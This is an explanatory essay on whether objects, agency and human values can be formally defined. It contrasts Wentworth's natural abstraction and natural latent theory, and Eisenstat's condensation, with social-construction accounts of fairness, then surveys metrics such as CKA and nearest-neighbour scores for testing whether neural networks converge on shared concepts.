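# Natural Abstractions or Social Constructions: Can Objects, Agency and Human Values Be Formally Defined?

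## Two views of concepts such as agency and human values

AI alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to make AI systems do what people want. Much of its theory uses ordinary words such as "object", "agent", "harm" and "value", which researchers try to define in mathematics or code. They need a definition of an agent to prove a theorem about agents, for example, and a rule for what counts as harm to write a program that screens for it.

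Researchers disagree about whether concepts such as agency and human values can be formally defined. On one view, many of these concepts are natural abstractions, which very different minds will arrive at because the structure of the world makes them useful. On the other view, societies create these concepts and continue to argue about them, so a formal definition fixes a meaning that people have not agreed on.

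The disagreement matters in practice when someone has to judge a proposed formula. One proposal is that an agent is anything that behaves as if it maximised expected utility, meaning that it gives every outcome a score and takes the action with the best score on average. Theorems show that, under certain assumptions, a system must behave as if it had such scores if nobody can drain money from it through a series of trades. In a 2022 episode of the research podcast AXRP, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, the independent alignment researcher John Wentworth described applying this idea to financial markets. Markets are extremely hard to exploit, and people readily talk about them as having goals and expectations. Yet a market as a whole has no such scores, because the prices at which it will trade depend on which of its traders have become rich, and so on the order of past trades.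 One could conclude that markets are not agents, or that the formula misses part of what "agent" means. Wentworth concluded that the formula needed work, but the mathematics alone does not require that conclusion.

A formula for "what humans value" faces an even earlier problem, because it isn't clear what the phrase refers to. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six things that an AI system might follow: instructions, intentions, revealed preferences (shown by people's choices), ideal preferences, interests and values. Alignment papers often don't choose among them. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) found that researchers often use words like "values" and "fairness" to signal a concern without making clear what, concretely, they are aligning. Some of the work it covers measures values with social science questionnaires,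 and some treats them as patterns inside a model.

### Abstractions, concepts and definitions

A water bottle contains something like 10²⁴ particles, but six numbers describe its position and orientation, three for each, with a few more if the lid moves. Those numbers are an abstraction, which is a summary of part of the world that keeps what matters for other questions and drops the rest. For example, whether a passing elbow will hit the bottle depends on those numbers and hardly at all on any particular molecule.

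A learner is any system, such as a person, an animal or a neural network, that forms concepts from data. A concept is an abstraction that a learner keeps and reuses. A child who has the concept of a bottle can recognise a new bottle and will expect it to hold water. In a neural network, a concept has to be a representation, the pattern of internal activity that encodes an input.

A formal definition settles, in mathematics or code, whether a concept applies to each modelled case. "A rigid container under two litres with one closable opening" is nearly a formal definition of "water bottle", but it includes perfume flasks and excludes the soft, foldable bottles that hikers carry. A definition captures a concept if the two agree across the definition's intended uses, including in new cases, and distorts it if they systematically disagree. Both errors would be tolerable in a definition used to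 sort rigid plastic for recycling, but not in one used to count how many hikers carry water.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth set out an early version of the hypothesis in *Alignment By Default* (2020), using trees as the example. A perfect molecule-by-molecule simulation of a forest contains everything there is to know about trees, but it has no labels for which molecules make up a tree, so anyone who wanted to count the trees would have to supply those labels. In many trained neural networks, across various designs and training data, "tree" corresponds to something as simple as the activity of one neuron, one channel, or one direction in the activity of a few neurons. Good prediction does not require such a simple representation, since the molecular simulation predicts perfectly without one.

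In Wentworth's explanation, noise hides most details of an object from distant observers. The exact position of a cell inside a tree, for example, affects the surroundings, but the jostling of air molecules swamps those effects before they reach an observer. Only a little information about the tree makes a predictable difference far away, so a learner with limited memory does well to keep that information and discard the rest. In this account, a concept is a natural abstraction if it summarises all the information that is relevant far away and if the summary does not depend much on what counts as "far away".

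The mechanism is easiest to see in a box of gas, the example in Wentworth's *The Plan* (2025). Each collision between two molecules multiplies an observer's uncertainty about their velocities. Soon, nothing the observer knew about single molecules helps to predict the gas. But collisions don't change the total energy, the number of molecules or the volume of the box. Those are the only quantities that a human, an alien or a superintelligence could use to predict the gas, however differently their minds work.

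In 2021 Wentworth split the hypothesis into three claims and proposed a kind of experiment for each. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) lists them:

- *Abstractability*: for most physical systems, a summary with far fewer variables than the system itself can hold the information relevant far away. To test this, simulate something realistic in fine detail and measure how many variables that information needs.
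- *Human-compatibility*: these summaries are the abstractions that people use in everyday thought and language. The test uses the same kind of simulation, and asks whether people recognise the summaries that come out.
- *Convergence*: a wide variety of learners come to use approximately the same summaries. To test this, train a learner in a simulated environment whose abstractions the experimenter already knows, and look for them inside the learner.

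Abstractability does not imply that human words name natural abstractions, since a world might compress neatly into summaries for which no human language has a word. The gas example is strong evidence for abstractability, at least in gases, but almost no evidence about whether "promise" or "cruelty" works the same way. In the slides *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth claims only that "most human concepts" are natural abstractions. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth mentions words that are "under social pressure to be bad abstractions" and suggests looking for them in politics.

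The experiments were hard to run. Finding which information survives at a distance requires averaging over enormous numbers of noise variables, and brute force cannot do that for any reasonably complex simulation. Wentworth had hoped to use simple approximations of small regions, but chaos is a property of a system's behaviour as a whole and does not show up in a small region. Six months of work instead produced mathematical results, chiefly the "telephone theorem", by which information passed along a long enough chain is in the limit either perfectly conserved or completely lost. Later work concerns natural latents, which are variables that, once known, make parts of the world independent of one another and that an observer can recover from each part alone.

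Wentworth also argues from how children learn words. There are 2^1,000,000 possible million-bit images, and so 2^(2^1,000,000) possible rules for sorting them into apples and everything else. A child would need around 2^1,000,000 labelled examples to find the right rule by elimination, but children need only one or two. They must therefore start with strong expectations about which groupings are worth a word, and natural abstractions would explain where those expectations come from. The arithmetic shows that the expectations exist, but not whether they come from the world or just from the kind of brain children share. In the second case, a machine might not have them.

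### Why alignment researchers want it to be true

If the hypothesis holds, people could find an AI system's concepts, understand them and point to them. *The Plan* relies on this possibility. Researchers would first learn enough about abstraction and agency to read a system's internal concepts reliably, then look through those concepts for a good target and redirect the system's search process towards it. Each step is easier if the system's concepts resemble human ones.

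The hard part is pointing to human values within a system. A system that predicts people well must contain their values somewhere, just as the simulated forest contains trees, but that doesn't help an engineer who cannot say where. A simple internal representation of human values would solve this problem. Even without one, a theory of abstraction would rule out nearly all the things that a system might wrongly take people to value, since people care about trees and windows and hardly ever about fluctuations in quantum fields.

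*Alignment By Default* gives Wentworth's rough odds as of 2020. He thought there was perhaps a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would end up with a simple representation of human values. If they did, he gave ordinary training a 10–20% chance of then producing an aligned system, which makes the overall chance about one in ten. Most of the pessimism comes from the second step, because any data about what people want is only a proxy for what they want, and a system may learn the proxy instead. So even if predictive systems do learn a simple concept of human values, most of the alignment problem would remain.

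The 70% estimate rests on an analogy. Trees are also messy products of evolution, yet "tree" is a natural concept. "Human" seems natural in the same way, and humans may have values roughly as trees have branching patterns. Wentworth said this step from a thing to its properties was the largest single source of doubt. A reader who commented on *The Plan* raised a different worry, that "love" and "humor" may be natural only for minds built like human ones. If so, a machine could share all our concepts of gases and bottles but lack the concepts we most want it to have.

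### The case that people make these concepts

Those who hold the opposing view can accept all of this about gases and trees, but they think fairness, harm and value are a different kind of concept. Courts, workplaces, families and religious communities establish what counts as fair treatment or as an injury, and these standards differ between communities and get revised. The concepts are real, as money is real, but they depend on what people do and accept. People also argue about what the concepts ought to cover, so anyone who chooses a formula that picks one answer is taking a side in that argument.

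The philosopher W. B. Gallie called such cases "essentially contested concepts". People dispute their proper use on reasonable grounds, and no neutral procedure ends the dispute. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) explains that, in Gallie's account, the words both describe and praise (or condemn), so more factual evidence does not settle who is using them correctly. *Mapping justice as a plural and contested concept in human--computer interaction* (2026) lists democracy, social justice and the rule of law among the standard examples, and concludes that designers who work with such concepts cannot avoid making normative choices.

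Critics drawing on the social sciences had made related arguments about AI in the 1990s, but the view entered present-day machine learning mainly through research on fairness. Computer scientists had written many definitions of fairness as a property of a model's inputs and outputs. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) replied that fairness belongs to whole social and legal systems, such as employment or criminal justice, and that software within such a system cannot be fair on its own. One form of this mistake, which they called the formalism trap, is to treat a mathematical definition as the full meaning of a social concept.

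Their strongest example is dismissal from a job. Firing a worker because of race is illegal, while firing the same worker for another reason may be legal, even though the outcome is the same. A definition that considers only outcomes must treat the two cases alike, so it gets one of them wrong. Adding the employer's reason to the model answers part of this objection, but which reasons are wrongful still depends on a society's history and categories, and legislatures, courts and campaigners keep changing the list.

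This way of thinking is common outside computer science. *Fairness Across Fields* (2026), which compares software engineering with the human sciences, found that human-science papers most often define fairness as a historical and sociopolitical construct shaped by power and inequality. Fewer papers tie it to anti-discrimination law and institutional rules.

Fairness fits the social construction view about as well as gases fit the natural abstraction view. Agency and human values are harder to place, and many concepts show some of both patterns. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that many cultures converged on something like "water" without coordination, but that the boundaries of higher-level scientific concepts have repeatedly changed.

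### Four questions in one dispute

"Natural or constructed?" runs together at least four questions, and they call for different evidence.

1. Do different learners converge on the same concept? Researchers can compare the representations inside trained models with one another and with human judgements.
2. What causes the convergence? It may come from the world, or from training data and design that the learners have in common. Changing the data and the design helps to tell which.
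3. Do people themselves agree about the concept? Surveys, experiments and comparisons between communities bear on this.
4. Does agreement make a definition right? That takes test cases, and a view of what the definition is for.

Evidence that different learners converge on a concept does not establish why they converge. *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (2026) compared the colours that people and vision-language models (systems trained on images together with text) associate with words. The best models frequently matched people for foods, animals and plants, though the models did not match people for words like "danger", "hope" and "feminism". For "banana", "pumpkin" and "pig", both people and models favoured an idealised, saturated colour over the literal one. The models probably picked this up from web material that reflects the human habit of remembering and depicting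 bananas as yellower than they are. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) likewise separates the claim that different models share a structure from the claim that this structure represents the world accurately.

People can also remain divided when the facts themselves cause learners to converge. COMPAS is a score that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica showed that its error rates differed between groups, and called it unfair. Northpointe, its maker, answered that its accuracy was equal across groups, and called it fair. Any competent learner would compute the same figures from the same records, because the figures depend on the records and not on the learner. ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about which figures must be equal for a score to be fair, and Selbst and colleagues note that mathematics alone cannot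 decide between conflicting definitions of fairness.

Finally, a formula based on a rule can be wrong even when people agree on the rule. Under a guideline of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, it is a warning sign if an employer selects applicants from one group at less than 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate. If an employer hires 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio is 30/50, or 60%, which is below the threshold. Computer scientists turned this threshold into a formal measure of bias and named it "disparate impact", after the legal doctrine. In the doctrine, falling below the threshold is only the first step. The employer may then show that the selection test was related to the job and a business necessity, and the applicant may answer that the employer refused to use an equally effective, less discriminatory test. An employer whose hiring is biased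 according to the formula can therefore still win the case, even if everyone in the courtroom accepts the 80% figure.

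## When one learner's concept can be translated into another's

To check whether two learners have converged on a concept, a researcher needs a standard for when their concepts match. Identical predictions are not enough because, as the philosopher W. V. O. Quine pointed out, two models can make all the same predictions about the world and still have completely different internal parts.

Suppose Alice and Bob are watching someone flip a coin. Alice thinks the coin has a fixed but unknown bias, and initially considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. Bob instead treats each flip as a random draw from an urn that starts with one red ball, for heads, and one white ball, for tails. After each draw, the ball goes back in along with a new ball of the same colour. Alice and Bob give exactly the same probability to every possible sequence of flips. After 7 heads in 10 flips, for example, both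 put the chance of heads on the next flip at 8/12. No number of further flips could show which of them is right, and nothing in Bob's model obviously corresponds to the coin's bias in Alice's model.

A latent variable, or latent, is an unobserved quantity that a model uses to explain observations. Alice's latent is the bias and Bob's is the contents of the urn. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of Bob's latent could work out hers. They want the guarantee to hold for any latent Bob might have, because people who deal with an AI system may not know in advance what concepts it uses.

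### Entropy

The answer relies on a way to measure uncertainty. An outcome with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of information, so surprising outcomes carry more. The entropy of a variable X is the average over its outcomes:

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x))

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a fair eight-sided die has 3 bits. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has only 0.469 bits, because anyone who bets on heads will usually be right.

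Conditional entropy, H(Y|X), is the average uncertainty about Y that remains for someone who knows X. It is zero exactly when X determines Y. The difference between H(Y) and H(Y|X) is the mutual information of X and Y, which measures how much knowing either one reduces uncertainty about the other on average.

### Mediation and redundancy

Take two well-separated chunks of gas in a sealed container that has settled to an even temperature. Let X₁ be the position and velocity of every molecule in one chunk, and X₂ the same for the other. To someone who doesn't know the temperature, the chunks are informative about each other, since fast molecules in one suggest fast molecules in the other. To someone who does know it, the details of one chunk are no further help in predicting the other. Temperature therefore *mediates* between the chunks. In general, a latent Λ mediates between two observables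 if they are independent given Λ:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

Temperature also has a second property. Either chunk alone is enough to work it out very precisely, so the gas stores the information many times over. A variable is *redundant* across the observables if each observable determines it separately, which means that there are functions f₁ and f₂ with

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

A natural latent is a variable that both mediates and is redundant. Many variables have only one of these properties. The full list of molecules in the first chunk mediates, but nobody could recover it from the second chunk, so it contains too much. Whether the gas is above 20 °C is nearly always easy to tell from either chunk, but this contains too little to mediate, because if one of two chunks above 20 °C is also above 30 °C, the other will be too.

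Real cases satisfy the two conditions only approximately, and the errors are measured in bits. With two observables, the mediation error is their mutual information given the latent. The redundancy error is the uncertainty about the latent that remains once one observable is known.

### The translation theorem

Wentworth and Lorell prove that if a latent M mediates between X₁ and X₂, and another variable R is redundant across them, then M determines R.

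When the conditions hold exactly, R is redundant, so it can be computed from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone, and the two results always match. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are independent once M is fixed, so the two results are independent too. But they are the same quantity, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it never varies. R therefore has just one possible value given M. When the conditions hold only approximately, the uncertainty about R that remains given M is at most the mediation error plus the redundancy errors for the two observables.

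The guarantee for Alice follows. If her latent is natural, it is redundant. Bob's latent, whatever it is, mediates between the observables, so it determines hers.

Natural latents are also the only latents with this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, because X₁ trivially mediates between X₁ and X₂. If Alice's latent has to be a function of any latent Bob might use, it has to be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so Alice's latent has to be a function of each variable separately, which is the definition of redundancy.

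A natural latent is therefore the smallest mediator, since every other mediator contains at least as much information. It is also the largest redundant variable. If Alice and Bob both have natural latents over the same observables, each latent determines the other, as temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit do. If only Alice's latent is natural, translation may work in only one direction. Bob might keep track of every molecule in the gas, for example. Alice's temperature is then easy to compute from Bob's latent, but his latent can't be recovered from the temperature.

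The one-way version would already be useful for alignment. If a person's concept is natural over some part of the world, then a machine that fully explains that part must contain the information needed to compute the concept. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists who work with natural latents could likewise expect a later theory to contain them, provided that the new theory keeps the old one's correct predictions and explains all the interactions between the same observables.

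### What the theorem assumes

Alice and Bob must make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, though they may disagree about everything else. This is plausible for a gas, because chaos stops any realistic observer from making much better predictions than the temperature allows. It is less plausible for human behaviour, which a powerful AI system might predict much better than people can. The theorem would then apply only to the aspects of behaviour where their predictions still agree.

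They must also agree on how to divide what they observe into X₁ and X₂. The two observables are usually separate in space or time, but the mathematics doesn't require that.

Finally, each learner's latent must account for all the dependence between the observables, which excludes learners with coarse concepts. If Bob only distinguishes "hot" from "cold", Bob's latent leaves some of the dependence between the chunks unexplained, and Alice cannot recover the temperature from it. Children, animals and small neural networks may often have similarly coarse concepts, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a concept natural to adults can be translated into theirs.

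### Two thousand coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell work through a numerical example with the same kind of coin that Alice and Bob were watching. Carol flips it 1,000 times and records the median, which for coin flips is the side that came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches are the observables.

The bias mediates exactly between the two batches, because they are independent given the bias. The median of the first batch is approximately redundant, because the first batch determines it exactly and the second batch nearly always has the same median. Given the second batch, the average uncertainty about the first median is about 0.058 bits.

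A rough calculation shows why the figure is so small. A batch of 1,000 flips determines the bias to within about 0.03. Given the second batch, the first median is therefore substantially uncertain only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. The prior probability of that range is 6%, and the uncertainty within it is about one bit, so the average is 0.06 bits.

Since the mediation error is zero, the theorem guarantees that the bias determines Carol's median to within 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Counting the two redundancy errors separately tightens this bound to 0.058 bits, because one of them is zero. The median carries one bit in total, so the bias determines nearly all of it.

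The theorem also covers Bob, who doesn't believe in biases. After the first 1,000 flips, Bob's urn holds 1,002 balls. The first batch affects Bob's predictions about the second only through the urn, so the urn's contents mediate between the batches. Carol's median must therefore be recoverable from the urn. If red balls outnumber white ones, the median was heads. The proportion of red balls also approximates Alice's bias.

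A batch of flips contains the bias only approximately, because no batch could reveal it to unlimited decimal places. Alice can reduce this error by rounding the bias, but that increases the mediation error. If she rounds to one decimal place, a batch will usually be enough to recover the rounded value, but two batches will then share some information about where the true bias lies within the rounded interval.

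The size of the observables also matters. Three flips treated as three separate observables have no good natural latent. Anything recoverable from a single flip contains at most one bit, so it would have to be more or less the result of that flip, which neither determines the other results nor makes them independent. Wentworth and Lorell recommend treating 1,000 rolls of a loaded die as two observables of 500 rolls each, because a single roll reveals very little about how the die is loaded and their bound on the error grows with the number of observables.

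### Two bits that usually agree

A smaller example shows how the test can fail. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and they agree 90% of the time. They might be two witnesses' answers to the same yes-or-no question. Is there a concept that captures what they have in common?

One candidate is the first bit. It mediates perfectly, but the second bit differs from it 10% of the time, which leaves a redundancy error of 0.469 bits. Another is a constant, which amounts to having no concept. A constant is perfectly redundant, but it explains none of the dependence between the bits, so its mediation error is all of their mutual information, 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. A third is a hidden bit of which X₁ and X₂ are both noisy copies, each wrong about 5.3% of the time.

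| Latent | Mediation error (bits) | Uncertainty given X₁ (bits) | Uncertainty given X₂ (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first bit, X₁ | 0 | 0 | 0.469 |
| A constant | 0.531 | 0 | 0 |
| A hidden bit behind both | 0 | 0.298 | 0.298 |

None of the three is close to natural, so translation between them is poor. If Alice uses X₁ as her latent and Bob uses X₂, each is left with 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the other's latent, nearly half of the one bit it contains. Their concepts differ even though both model the same data well.

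If the bits agree 99.9% of the time, the redundancy error of the first bit falls to about 0.011 bits. For most purposes Alice and Bob then share a concept, even though one calls it X₁ and the other calls it X₂. A constant does even worse than before, with a mediation error of 0.989 bits. Naturalness comes in degrees, with no special threshold between 90% and 99.9%, and how much error is acceptable depends on how the concept will be used.

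### Objections to the earlier mathematics

The 2025 theorems followed several years of less finished work, which other alignment researchers examined closely in 2023. Some of their objections still apply.

The most fundamental problem was that the choice of variables can determine which abstractions exist. For example, suppose two particles on a line are always on the same side of the origin. Their positions contain redundant information, because either position shows which side both particles are on. But physicists often describe such a pair by its centre of mass and the displacement between the particles. The displacement doesn't show which side they are on, so this description of the same system lacks that redundancy.

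Wentworth replied that physics provides a strongly preferred way to divide up the world. Causes act locally, he argued, so there is no good reason to use a variable that mixes five distant patches of space. People can still describe each patch in different ways, but this doesn't change what can be learned about one patch from another. The critics were not fully persuaded, and answered that the centre of mass is a reasonable variable and that a long series of local changes to overlapping patches can end up mixing distant ones.

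The 2025 paper handles this by assuming that the learners agree on a division. The theorem is correct under that assumption, but anyone who applies it has to defend the division they use. Distance justifies the division for a gas, but for fairness the observables could be individual verdicts, whole legal systems or the reactions of the people affected, and these might not all lead to the same latent.

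A second complaint was that the earlier theorems held only in infinite limits. The telephone theorem describes what information survives along an infinitely long chain, but useful abstractions often survive only part of the way. A gear's speed, for example, matters to someone a few feet away but makes no difference in another galaxy. Another of Wentworth's theorems required infinitely many variables, and one critic pointed out that the world contains only finitely many windows. Wentworth agreed that the theory needed finite approximations, and later admitted that they had been harder to find than expected. The 2025 theorems meet this objection because they need only two observables and have explicit error bounds.

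They do not answer a related objection about computation. Entropy measures whether information is present, but not how hard it is to extract. An encrypted file contains all the information in the original for anyone with unlimited computing power, yet it is useless to a reader without the key. Similarly, Bob's latent might determine Alice's through a function that no one could find or run. Wentworth accepted this point completely in 2023. The 2025 guarantee is still about entropy, so it shows that a translation exists, but not that anyone could carry it out.

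The critics also objected that there had been no major experiments nearly two years after Wentworth announced a project to test the hypothesis. Wentworth said that there had been some simple checks on networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, and that the aim at that stage was to find the right ideas quickly rather than to convince outsiders. The 2025 paper contains proofs and a short calculation, but no new experiments on trained models. For evidence that real learners converge, it relies on other work, including other researchers' comparisons of neural networks.

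### Condensation

A single natural latent works poorly for nested concepts. In a large collection of firs and acacias, the individual trees aren't independent even given everything that trees have in common, because one fir still provides a lot of information about other firs. Adding the features of firs to the latent doesn't help, because those features can't be recovered from an acacia. So no single latent over the individual trees passes both tests, even though "tree" and "fir" both seem to be good concepts.

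Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, deals with many latents at once. Eisenstat (2026), in *Research directions in condensation*, describes it as a mathematical theory of how to organise descriptions of the world into conceptual parts. Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, explains it using the analogy of an information desk. Visitors bring one or more questions, and clerks look up the answers in notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps to answer, and a clerk has to fetch every notebook tagged with any of the visitor's questions. The goal is to fetch as little text as possible.

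Suppose one question is about fluid mechanics and another is about population dynamics. Both answers need the same 20 pages on differential equations. Fluid mechanics needs another 40 pages and population dynamics another 30. With a single notebook, every visitor waits for all 90 pages. Two self-contained notebooks, of 60 and 50 pages, work well for visitors with one question, but a visitor who asks both gets 110 pages, including the differential equations twice. The best arrangement is three notebooks, with the one on differential equations tagged for both questions. The clerk then fetches 60, 50 or 90 pages, the minimum in each case. Minimizing the pages fetched therefore makes "differential equations" a separate concept.

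In the probabilistic version of the theory, latents replace notebooks and entropy replaces page counts. Each set of questions has a score, which is the total entropy of the latents that contribute to the answers. Each latent counts only for the entropy it adds to the more general latents above it. The score is never lower than the joint entropy of the answers. If it equals that minimum for every set of questions, the latents are a perfect condensation.

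*A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) applies the score to 36 points on a plane, which fall into four clusters within two larger groups. A model that predicts each point from all the earlier ones does badly on most sets of points, because answering a question about just one late point requires all the earlier ones. A model that generates all the points from one block of random numbers does well only on questions about the whole set. The model that comes close to the minimum on most sets has separate latents for the groups, the centres of the clusters and their shared shape. It doesn't quite reach the minimum because a small number of points only roughly determines the centre of a cluster.

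Eisenstat's main theorem is that people who condense the same data well will end up with corresponding concepts. If two condensations are perfect, any latent in one, together with all the more general latents above it, contains exactly the same information as the matching set in the other. If the condensations are only nearly perfect, some of that information can leak into neighbouring concepts, and recovering it may require a slightly larger set. In *Elementary condensation*, Kirchner (2026) sums this up as the claim that there is a right answer to which concepts are in the data.

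The two theories are closely related. Gillen and Chiang show that any natural latent gives a simple condensation, with one shared latent at the top and each observable's own details below it. Agreement between two natural latents is therefore a special case of Eisenstat's result. Conversely, a good condensation gives a weaker kind of natural latent for any group of observables, which can be recovered even when any one observable is left out. This weaker condition is often more realistic, since a dog can be recognized from all but one of its atoms, but not from a single atom.

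Some data can't be condensed well. Suppose two fair coins settle the answers to two questions, and a third question asks whether the coins match. Each answer alone takes 1 bit. Any two take 2 bits, and so do all three, because any two imply the third. A perfect condensation would need a 1-bit notebook for each pair of questions, which makes 3 bits, and a notebook of minus 1 bit shared by all three questions to bring the total back to 2. Demski also notes that condensation, like natural latents, ignores how much computation is needed. Its rules about visitors with several questions and clerks who fetch every tagged notebook are hard to justify except by the theorems they make possible.

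According to Demski, Eisenstat considers Wentworth's theory too objective because it suggests that there is one correct way to represent the world. Eisenstat prefers to think of concepts as something different agents can share, and avoids calling the starting variables "observations" because dividing experience into variables already imposes a conceptual scheme. But Demski points out that the mathematics doesn't reflect this preference. If the starting variables are fixed and a perfect condensation exists, there is a correct set of latents. Agents can still disagree about which variables to start with, as they can with natural latents.

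### Whether a natural latent exists, and who will use it

Neither theory shows that any particular human concept is natural. With two observables, an exact natural latent exists only if some function of one always equals some function of the other and the observables are independent given that shared value. A gas at an even temperature very nearly meets these conditions. For other concepts, including those of everyday physical objects, someone still has to choose the observables and measure the errors, and the theorem does not guarantee that the errors will be small.

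The test doesn't separate concepts that come from nature from those that come from society, either. If judges in different towns all apply the same law, an outsider could learn the law by watching any of the courts. The law is then redundant across the courts, even though a legislature invented it and could repeal it. It may also mediate between them, if the judges have little else in common. Learning the law would help the outsider predict verdicts, and the outsider could not change it just by adopting a different concept. So a concept can be both socially constructed and natural in this mathematical sense, at least while the practice is stable.

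The existence of a natural latent also doesn't show that learners will use it. Wentworth and Lorell give two informal reasons to expect that they often will. A learner that can keep only limited information about one observable to predict another will tend to keep the smallest sufficient summary, which is the natural latent. A learner that can't rely on any single input will tend to track whatever it can recover from several of them, and the natural latent is the most informative variable of that kind.

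There may be far too many natural latents to learn. Dogs in general may have one, but so may grey dogs, three-legged dogs and grey three-legged dogs. One of the 2023 critics expected that any definition loose enough to include windows would also include a great many other abstractions, and that a mind's design, training and goals would determine which ones it paid attention to. If so, two learners could divide up the same world differently, even if their concepts could in principle be translated.

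## Measuring whether trained models form the same concepts

The translation theorem gives conditions under which two learners' concepts must correspond, but it doesn't show whether real neural networks have corresponding concepts. Researchers usually test this in four steps.

1. Choose a set of inputs, such as 1,000 photographs. To compare an image network with a language network, pair each photograph with a caption.
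2. Run the inputs through both networks and record the activity of a layer. This gives each input a list of numbers, or vector, in each network.
3. Compute a score for how similar the two sets of vectors are.
4. Compare the score with what two unrelated networks would get by chance.

Vectors from different networks can't be compared directly. One network may use 384 numbers per input and another 4,096, and the first number in one doesn't correspond to the first number in the other. Researchers therefore compare relations between inputs. For example, if photographs of a cat and a dog have similar vectors in an image network, they check whether the captions also have similar vectors in a language network.

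A global score uses every pair of inputs at once. A common one is centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each network, subtract the average vector, then fill a table with the inner product of every pair of vectors, which is large when two vectors are long and point the same way. If the two tables are K and L,

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

The score is 1 if one table is a multiple of the other.

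The mutual nearest-neighbour score compares only each input's k nearest neighbours in the two networks. It is the fraction of these k neighbours that are the same in both networks, averaged over all inputs.

### A six-item example

Suppose there are six photographs with captions, and each network represents an input as a single number, its position on a line. Let k be 2.

| Item | Position (image) | Nearest two (image) | Position (caption) | Nearest two (caption) | Shared |
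|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | dog, wolf | 0 | dog, wolf | 2 |
| Dog | 2 | wolf, cat | 1 | cat, wolf | 2 |
| Wolf | 3 | dog, cat | 4 | forest, dog | 1 |
| Forest | 10 | lake, boat | 5 | wolf, lake | 1 |
| Lake | 12 | boat, forest | 8 | boat, forest | 2 |
| Boat | 13 | lake, forest | 10 | lake, forest | 2 |

The networks share 10 of 12 neighbours, so the score is 0.83. CKA gives 0.89.

CKA can change even when the first score does not. If the image network put the forest, lake and boat at 1,000, 1,002 and 1,003, every item would keep the same neighbours, so the first score would still be 0.83, but CKA would fall to 0.72.

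Two unrelated networks would score k/(n − 1) on average, where n is the number of items. Here that is 2/5, or 0.4. Shuffling the captions shows how much the score varies by chance. Of the 720 ways to match six captions to six photographs, 72 score at least 0.83. One random matching in ten therefore does as well as the correct one, so the score of 0.83 in this example is no evidence that the networks agree. With 1,024 inputs and k = 10, unrelated networks would average below 0.01.

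### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they are trained with different goals and on different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Here, the shadows are images and text.

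Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models on photographs of places. Models that did well on a wide range of other visual tasks had representations more similar to one another than those of weaker models. They then compared language models with vision models on captioned images from Wikipedia. Language models that were better at predicting text tended to have higher mutual nearest-neighbour scores with the vision models.

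The highest score was 0.16, which means that the two models shared on average 1.6 of each input's ten nearest neighbours. That is about sixteen times the chance level but far below the maximum of 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 was noise or a real difference.

They also gave a mathematical argument for convergence. Some networks learn by telling pairs of observations that occur close together from random pairs. For such a network, the best representation makes the similarity of two observations a and b equal, up to a constant, to

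log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b)) ]

This number is high if a and b occur together more often than they would by chance. If every event had exactly one picture and one description, any two pictures would occur together as often as their descriptions, and both networks would learn the same similarities. Colours fit this argument quite well. Similarities learned from which colours appear together in images roughly match how people perceive colours, and so do similarities learned from how colour words are used in text.

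Most things people write about correspond less closely to images than colours do. Many captions suit the same photograph, and Huh and colleagues give the example of "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is easy to write but hard to photograph. They suggest that the information shared by two kinds of input limits how similar their representations can become. The argument is therefore weakest for concepts such as freedom and fairness, which matter most in the dispute over social construction.

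### Correcting for chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two ways in which larger models can get higher scores by chance.

Greater width and depth can both raise the similarity score that two networks would get by chance. Width is the number of values in each vector. The chance level of centered kernel alignment (CKA) grows roughly in proportion to the width divided by the number of inputs, while that of the nearest-neighbour score doesn't depend on width. Depth matters because researchers don't know in advance which layers will match, so they usually compare every pair of layers and report the best score. A 24-layer network and a 32-layer network have 768 such pairs, and the best of 768 chance scores can look like real similarity. More capable models tend to be wider and deeper, so they could appear to converge even if they did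 not.

The correction uses the same shuffling as the six-item example. Gröger and colleagues kept one network's vectors in order, shuffled the other's in the same way at every layer, and again took the best score over all pairs of layers. Repeating this many times gives a threshold τ that only about 5% of shuffles exceed. An observed score s then becomes

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if s is below τ. The six-item score becomes zero, because its threshold is also 0.83.

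Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which items are close to one another, but not on the overall geometry or even on the distances between neighbours. They called this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

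### Which items are related, and how far apart they are

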